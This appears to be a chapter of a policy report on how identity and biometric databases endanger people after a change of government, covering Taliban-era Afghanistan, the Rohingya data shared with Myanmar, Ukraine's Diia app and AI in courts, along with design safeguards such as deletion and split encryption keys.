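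Killings of former soldiers are much better documented than the role databases played in them. Lighthouse Reports' *Hunted by the Taliban* (2025) counted at least 110 killings of former security personnel since 2023, each confirmed by two independent sources. Three former members of elite units said their captors had tortured them for colleagues' contact details. One of them was asked about a particular colleague and learned after his release that the man was dead. The Taliban had apparently used the contacts in a prisoner's phone to get the kind of information that people feared they would get from the payroll.

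*Motives and victim profiles*, an analysis by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), adds that the motives for such killings are hard to establish. Some involve personal feuds, and in a few areas tribes have negotiated deals that protect former soldiers. Several of the agency's sources saw no pattern in who was targeted. The killers could still have used a payroll, which lists people of every rank, but these findings make it harder to attribute deaths to one.

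The identity card has outlasted the government that introduced it. By September 2026, Afghanistan had issued more than 18.3 million cards, according to Taliban authorities cited in *More Than 800,000 Electronic ID Cards Distributed in Afghanistan* (Rahmati, 2026). *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* (McConvey, 2026) reports that millions of Afghans returning from abroad struggle to get one. The same database can expose a judge in hiding and give a returning family the papers it needs, so destroying it would also have hurt people.

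### The Rohingya lists

Personal data can also reach a hostile government through an agreement. More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled mass killings and expulsion in Myanmar for neighbouring Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government jointly began registering the refugees. Staff took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs and recorded each family's place of origin. Registered refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food and medical care in the camps.

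According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh sent Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 Rohingya refugees between 2018 and 2021, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar approved about 42,000. UNHCR said that the lists from 2019 onwards used data from its joint registration with Bangladesh, though it didn't draw up the lists itself.

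The two organisations disagree about whether the refugees consented. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of them, and 23 said that when they registered, staff did not mention sharing data with Myanmar. The other said he was asked but didn't think he could refuse and still get the card. Refugees received a printed receipt with a box showing whether Myanmar could have their information. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read, and one of those three found the box marked "yes" although nobody had asked him.

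UNHCR replied that staff had asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's consent at least twice and explained that refusing would not affect aid. It also argued that the records helped to establish where families had lived, and so their right to return. This argument is serious because Myanmar treats these people as foreigners and most of them have no papers. UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm from the sharing. Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return by the time Human Rights Watch published its findings.

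The interviews can't show how many of the 830,000 gave valid consent, because the 24 people interviewed were far from typical. Myanmar had approved 21 of them, compared with about 5% of everyone on the lists. UNHCR could help settle this by publishing how many people refused to share their data with Myanmar. Some refugees had protested against the registration because they feared it would lead to forced returns. If almost nobody then refused, many probably didn't understand what they were being asked or didn't feel free to say no.

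Other problems don't depend on the refugees' memories. UNHCR's policy requires a data protection impact assessment before an agreement like this one, but the agency acknowledged that it had done several smaller risk assessments and not a full one. Its general guidelines also say that it should not share information on individual cases with the country a refugee has fled.

UNHCR had written rules and far more experience with refugee data than most national regulators have with AI. But it was working under an agreement with Bangladesh that it said it couldn't show Human Rights Watch without the government's permission. An international agency can bring skill to a weak state without being independent enough to refuse the host government.

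In February 2021 Myanmar's army, which had driven the Rohingya out, overthrew the civilian government. Anyone who had agreed to share their data before the coup had no practical way to get it back. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, researcher Zara Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that shared biometric data would be almost impossible to get rid of. Human Rights Watch's *Malaysia forcibly returning Myanmar refugees risks lives* (2026) finds that conditions for a safe return still don't exist.

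### Ukraine's app and the courts

Ukraine shows what a digital system can do in wartime if the state survives. Its app, Diia, combines identity documents with public services, and Just Security's *Beyond the Battlefield* describes how it has given people access to benefits and documents during the war. A displaced family can carry its papers on a phone when the local office has closed or is under occupation.

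Just Security also warns about cyberattacks, damaged data and loss of public trust, but it gives no figures for errors or successful appeals. Even under martial law, Ukraine's constitution bars the state from restricting people's right to challenge officials in court or complain to parliament's human rights commissioner. But the martial law decree of February 2022 listed privacy and voting among the rights that the state could limit. Someone wrongly refused a benefit therefore kept a formal right to a review, while the public had less power over how the state used people's data. It is unclear how often anyone has used the courts or the commissioner to correct a decision made through Diia.

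A right to go to court is also less useful when there are too few judges. Walsh and de Klerk Wolters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations*, report that Ukraine's courts have kept operating despite destroyed or occupied buildings and thousands of vacant judicial posts. Their study for DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, also covers Afghanistan, where the Taliban removed every judge and disbanded the bar association, and Haiti, where gangs have left little of the formal justice system.

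The study draws on published research and 34 interviews with 35 justice professionals, AI specialists and staff of international organisations. It finds encouraging signs from around the world that AI can lower costs and make courts more efficient, but little hard evidence from fragile states. It is unclear whether AI increases trust in courts, and misuse could clearly reduce it. The researchers found most interviewees through DCAF's contacts and people those contacts recommended. This is a reasonable way to learn what courts are trying, but it can't measure how much time or money a pilot saved.

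Courts in fragile states already use AI for tasks such as drafting documents, transcription, interpreting and sorting cases by urgency. Some of this is "shadow AI", tools that staff use without official approval. The study cites a UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and other judicial staff in 96 countries, in which 44% said they had used ChatGPT for work but fewer than 10% had received any guidelines. If a court doesn't know that a judge used a chatbot, it can't tell the defendant or check the result.

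Faster paperwork may not shorten the wait for a decision either. Suppose a court receives 1,000 cases a month and its judges can decide 900. The backlog will grow by 100 a month even if software transcribes every hearing instantly. The software shortens the wait only if it frees judges to decide more cases or helps people settle disputes without a judge.

Still, refusing to use digital systems has drawbacks, as Walsh and de Klerk Wolters acknowledge. After the fall of Syria's Assad government in 2024, the transitional authorities stopped registering births, deaths, marriages and property for several months, which left people without documents they needed for aid and public services. Liang (2026) reports in *Syria advances digital public infrastructure with civil service app, biometric IDs* that the new government was preparing biometric identity documents by September 2026. Their designers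 can still decide what to record and who can search it.

### Protections that can outlast a government

Those designers can't estimate from case reports how likely a disaster is. Nobody has counted the governments that lost control of a database and then checked how many of their successors abused it. Quiet transfers of power attract little attention, so the known cases may exaggerate the danger. But people who were tracked down through a database may be dead or too frightened to talk, so other cases may be missing. A government can still plan for a rare event if the consequences could be severe.

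An agency can start by collecting less data. A payroll doesn't need to record a soldier's religion or the home address of the person who recommended him. Afghanistan's earlier police payroll held names, ranks and bank details but no biometrics. Leaving out biometrics weakens protection against fraud, since a name is easier to invent than a fingerprint. One compromise is to store the fingerprint only on the person's card. An official can then check that the card belongs to the person holding it, but nobody can use a fingerprint to search the whole population. The agency also can't catch someone who registers twice under different names, and preventing this was a major reason for collecting biometrics.

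Deleting old records limits how much new rulers can inherit. Suppose a government has a 3% chance each year of losing control of its databases. The chance that this happens while a record is still stored is about 46% if the record is kept for 20 years and 6% if it is deleted after two. But deletion can destroy evidence that someone needs to claim a pension or appeal a decision. It also has to reach every copy. Two US military sources told Human Rights Watch that the handheld scanners used in Afghanistan could each store at least several thousand profiles, so wiping a central server would leave the profiles on the scanners untouched.

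Storing data abroad can keep it away from whoever captures the capital. Bajak reports that the German company that supplied the voter-checking technology for Afghanistan's 2019 election kept the voters' biometric records. If it held them outside the country, they were beyond the Taliban's reach, although the Taliban might still have obtained printed voter lists. An independent copy can also protect people from their own officials, as photographs of Afghan vote tallies did in 2010. But a government that stores data abroad depends on a foreign company or state, which could cut off access or pass the data to someone else, as Bangladesh did when it sent the records it held on the Rohingya to Myanmar.

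A shutdown plan should settle in advance who can lock or erase a system, and after what event. On 25 August 2021, ten days after Kabul fell, thirty-seven digital rights groups called for Afghanistan's digital identity systems to be shut down and, where possible, erased. By then, the people best able to do this were fleeing or in hiding. An earlier plan might have worked, but such plans also carry risks. A false alarm could leave soldiers unpaid or families without aid, and a corrupt minister could erase evidence of theft.

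Engineers could reduce the reliance on a last-minute decision by encrypting the data and dividing the key among five organisations, at least three of which must renew access each month. If officials flee and the renewals stop, the data becomes unreadable. This protection does not require a court or regulator to act after a coup, but it depends on having honest organisations in place beforehand. An internet failure could also lock a country out of its records during a war, and the scheme does not protect data that officials have already copied.

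Not building the system avoids most of these problems. Kimery (2026) reports in *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting* that RAND, an American research institute, recommends that security agencies justify their need for biometric and AI systems before buying them. This resembles Green's proposal for welfare algorithms. RAND's approach requires a capable reviewer only at the start, but that reviewer has to consider who might govern in ten years, a subject officials may be reluctant to discuss in writing.

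### When the person in control is the abuser

Giving people more control over a machine does not always make it safer, though most oversight rules assume it does. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer show why. A Taliban commander with a working scanner has power over what happens to a traveller, information about who the traveller is, and the self-control to carry out a decision. He lacks only the intention to protect people, so better training and a clearer screen would make him more dangerous.

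Accuracy can be harmful for the same reason. The failed scan may have saved the life of the commander the Taliban detained, though a false match could just as easily have killed a farmer. An explanation of why the software identified someone would help an honest judge find a mistake, but an interrogator might also use it to decide which relative to visit next.

Removing people from the process might not protect anyone, because abusive rulers need technicians, clerks and police officers, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. According to one person familiar with one of the Afghan systems, the Taliban detained two senior employees of its maintenance company to force the company to keep working, but the company refused. A fully automatic system would have needed less of the company's help.

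Designers can't rely on that kind of courage, so they should add other protections. They can require several people to approve any search of the whole population, and they can leave out functions that list people by ethnicity or former employer. New rulers with skilled engineers could eventually add those functions if the data were still there. Until then, a request for such a list would have to go through people who might delay it long enough for someone to escape.
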